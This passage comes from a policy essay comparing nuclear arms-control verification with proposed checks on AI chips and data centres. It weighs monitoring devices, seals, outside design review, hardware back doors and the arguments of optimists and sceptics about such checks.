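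*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends this kind of monitoring device, which should be as simple as possible and, in many cases, disconnected from the internet. An offline device cannot easily send stolen data to the monitor, and the monitor cannot sabotage many devices at once with a remote command. The main drawback is lower precision, which is acceptable if the agreement can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. Achieving the smallest margins of error might require a separate device for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices.

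*Host-readable output* protects the host against leaks as long as the host can recompute each report or the device has no choice about what to send. A splitter on the outgoing fibre would let the host read the output. This works just as well when every device has the same flaw, because the host checks the output and doesn't have to understand the circuits. But it does little for the monitor. For example, the Americans' ability to read the reports from their data centres doesn't assure China that the reports are true.

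A report that the host has read and approved may also reveal more than it seems to. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that a series of summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of outages could show how reliable a country's computers are. The monitor might store the reports and analyze them later with better methods. The parties should therefore limit how often the devices report and how long the monitor keeps the data.

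The hardest practice to copy is the *manual fallback*, which protects against broken instruments, false readings and disputes over both. It works only if inspectors have another way to answer the same question. At Votkinsk the inspectors could open a canister, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computation. They could count chips, read power meters or have a sample of the work repeated on other machines, but each of these answers only part of the question.

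Information from people may be a better fallback. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, neither of which needs new technology. Many people would have to keep quiet about a large secret project. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. This safeguard will weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering, and a government could restrict a secret project to a few carefully chosen staff.

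The parties could also adapt the Votkinsk rule on breakdowns. If a device failed, the data centre could carry on after a few hours, unless the host had caused the fault. If an outside vendor supplied the device, the vendor might have caused the fault, so the agreement would have to settle in advance who bears the consequences.

### Practices that protect a sound device

*Sealed custody* addresses the risk that the host tampers with a device after the monitor has accepted it. China would need to add its own marks to the enclosures, as the inspectors in Norway did with glitter, and return often enough to notice a break-in. Baker sketches a routine for AI chips in which inspectors name serial numbers at random, the operator presents those chips, and the inspectors check them for tampering. Video cameras cover the rooms and the journeys between sites. Baker thinks such inspections, combined with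 tracking the chips' locations, could have at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting each attempt. That estimate assumes inspectors can recognise a tampered chip, which is still very difficult. A seal only keeps a device as it was when the inspectors sealed it, so any hidden switch installed at the factory would remain.

The IAEA's *control of updates* prevents anyone from adding a function after the examination. It works only if the device refuses unapproved software and reviewers can keep up with new versions. For 1,000 simple devices, the parties could do without updates by storing the program in memory that nobody can rewrite, but then they could not repair mistakes. Ansari notes that if cryptographers abandon a method built into hardware, someone has to replace the hardware. The parties could manage that for 1,000 small devices but not for a country's AI chips, whose firmware would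 need regular changes that both governments approved.

*Random selection* also transfers better to a small device than to an AI chip. It depends on unbroken custody, and inspectors could carry away 50 small devices on the day they chose them. Fifty AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $1.5 million, which is little for a major treaty. Examining them is the greater obstacle, because imaging a single layer of one chip could take one microscope years.

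*Anonymous purchase* is the weakest of the nine practices. It protects a buyer from targeted tampering only if the product has many other customers, and nobody else would want the 1,000 monitoring devices. China could still buy the standard parts inside them anonymously, such as memory chips and optical receivers, and compare these with the parts in the finished devices. A monitor could hardly buy AI chips anonymously under many proposed agreements, which would track every advanced chip from the factory to its destruction and record who owns it.

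### Practices that test the design

The IAEA has laboratories from another country look for weaknesses in its instruments. This *outside vulnerability assessment* is the best chance of finding a flaw that all 1,000 devices share. The company would have to disclose the whole design, and the doubting side would have to trust the reviewers. China would want to do its own assessment before production began, and a third country could do another.

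In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) propose that neutral bodies do such work, with the strictest checks on chips where an attack would do the most harm. They found that no single technique gives enough protection. Drawing on that survey, Cankaya and colleagues list threats such as malicious circuit designs bought from another company, altered impurities in the transistors, and the wrong piece of silicon inside the finished package.

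Publishing the design would help the reviewers. One specialist interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* described a hardware security laboratory that does 90 per cent of its attack testing on open-source systems. These systems are easier to study, and their makers tend to be more willing to fix the flaws the laboratory finds.

Finding the reviewers may be harder. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI could do some of the checking, but as Daley points out, it also gives cheats better ways to evade detection.

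*Joint design* addresses the same threat earlier by letting each government remove anything it does not understand before the company builds it. The company would have to give up control of the design and become a contractor. The work would also take years, as AVNG took more than seven from contract to demonstration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates one to three years to add a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers, and two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time to replace most of the old ones. It also finds little precedent for a fast processor that both sides trust. A simple traffic recorder should be much easier to design together.

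The parties could also use two designs instead of one. A Chinese company could make a second device, and a splitter could give both devices the same signal, as in Cankaya's proposals. If the American device reported falsely, the two reports would disagree, whether its maker had rigged one device or all 1,000. The United States would have to admit Chinese electronics to its data centres under this arrangement, so it would need to be able to read everything they sent.

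### How AI chips differ from nuclear instruments

A nuclear instrument is separate from the object it measures. Rokkasho comes closest to an exception, because inspectors get data from some of the gauges that the operator uses to run the plant. An AI chip that monitors itself has even less separation, since it does the work that the agreement restricts and also reports on that work. The monitoring party cannot replace it with a simpler instrument.

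The Mayak planners preferred older processors that were easier to check. An AI chip is so much more complicated than those that an examination thorough enough for a treaty might never finish.

Even if an assessment of an AI chip did finish, it might come too late. The neutron detector from the INF Treaty served for about three decades. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work because the weapons have not fundamentally changed, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. New AI chips appear about once a year, so a two-year assessment would approve a model that data centres were already replacing. A separate monitoring device could stay in service longer if the cables and signals around it did not change.

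Reciprocity is also weaker when one country's companies supply both sides. At Votkinsk and Magna, each government had to admit the other's equipment, so each had a reason to want fair rules for hosts. With the 1,000 devices, only China admits foreign electronics. It could veto the design, but since the United States would host no Chinese devices, China could not threaten to treat American concerns about them in the same way. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any mechanism that gives the producing countries this kind of leverage, especially the power to switch chips off remotely.

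If Chinese data centres used chips from Huawei, a Chinese company that has worked on confidential computing, the United States would face the same problem in reverse. That would restore some reciprocity, because each side would have a reason to accept strict outside assessment of its own vendor in return for access to the other's.

The vendor also has interests that may differ from its government's. A proven back door could lose it customers around the world, so it has a commercial reason to resist one. But it also wants to protect its designs and release fast chips on time. Nuclear weapons laboratories had secrets too, but they worked for the governments that signed the treaties. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are leading that of AI.

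The vendor's size may provide some protection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a specialist with manufacturing experience who said that many people at the factory would normally know about a change to an existing chip design, because it requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. One of them might therefore report a back door added late. They would be much less likely to expose a flaw that a few designers put in at the start and disguised as a mistake.

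### Optimists and sceptics

Baker's 2023 study argues in detail for cautious optimism about verifying rules on large-scale AI training. It found no known major failures in the strongest system of each of three kinds: IAEA inspections under their expanded rules, American and Russian inspections of each other's missiles, and the test ban sensor network. Weaker systems did fail. Before 1991, for example, IAEA inspectors visited declared sites in Iraq while a secret weapons programme operated in neighbouring buildings.

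Baker argues that two preparations, though "tall orders", would reduce the foreseeable problems of AI verification to ones that governments have managed before. The first is to develop secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. The second is to start with a limited system that governments can easily expand.

The nuclear cases support the second preparation. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors, and much of the procedure from Votkinsk later became part of START. AI companies could begin the same way, with voluntary tests of commercial models.

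The first preparation is much harder to reconcile with the cases. The warhead projects looked for such a method for far simpler electronics, and no treaty ever used the result. The good record Baker describes comes from treaties that did not need one.

Baker also writes that nuclear arms control offers "no obvious analogues to software or hardware-centered verification". That claim is too strong, since the IAEA reviews the software in shared instruments and the Mayak planners wanted to rebuild the host's program from its source code. But these examples make the precedent less encouraging, because nuclear verification has its weakest record in checking complex electronics.

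Baker's later work gives the chips a smaller role. The 2023 study considered verification through mechanisms built into AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, with Baker as first author, treats these mechanisms as one of six largely independent verification layers and warns that untrusted suppliers are a severe problem for that layer.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful about existing chips. He thinks confidential computing is "probably enough to get us started", at least for commercial models, but accepts that it was not designed to withstand a great power. For state secrets, he proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. He stresses that both sides can inspect every byte of a program, whereas nobody can inspect a human inspector's memory that way. That is a real advantage, but the approved program would still run on circuits that one side may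 have rigged.

The neutron detectors were kept in a storeroom that neither side could open alone, which is a modest precedent for the neutral data centre. But a data centre would hold far more complicated machines than the storeroom's few simple instruments, and it would have to be on some country's territory.

Among the sceptics, Fujimoto and Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory argue that nuclear verification relied on physical measurements that experts could validate independently, and that AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. Their example, the INF neutron detector, supports the argument because inspectors could open a canister and look. Warhead measurements don't support it as well, since the monitor could see only an indicator light and not the data behind it. Experts can also independently check some facts about AI, such as the number of chips in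 a room or whether a repeated computation gives the same answer. The argument is therefore stronger against rules about what an AI model might do than against rules about how much computing a country uses.

Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some arms control agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. A country that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance may have no comparable reason for restraint. The cases can suggest how to check a device, but they give no reason to expect a government that leads in AI to agree to have one installed.

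Daley also describes a cycle in which the host restricts access because it fears spying, and the restrictions leave the monitor uncertain. The monitor then asks for more access, which makes the host more afraid. The warhead projects closely followed the first half of this cycle. At Votkinsk, the two governments escaped it by agreeing on exactly what the X-ray could show and letting the host measure the beam.

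No instrument can settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963, Daley recalls, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from seismology, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Opponents of a complete ban could argue that the Soviet Union might muffle an explosion in a huge cavity. Opponents of an AI agreement could argue that a chip might contain a hidden switch. That would be easier to argue, because digging a cavity takes years of visible work, while a rigged chip looks like any other.
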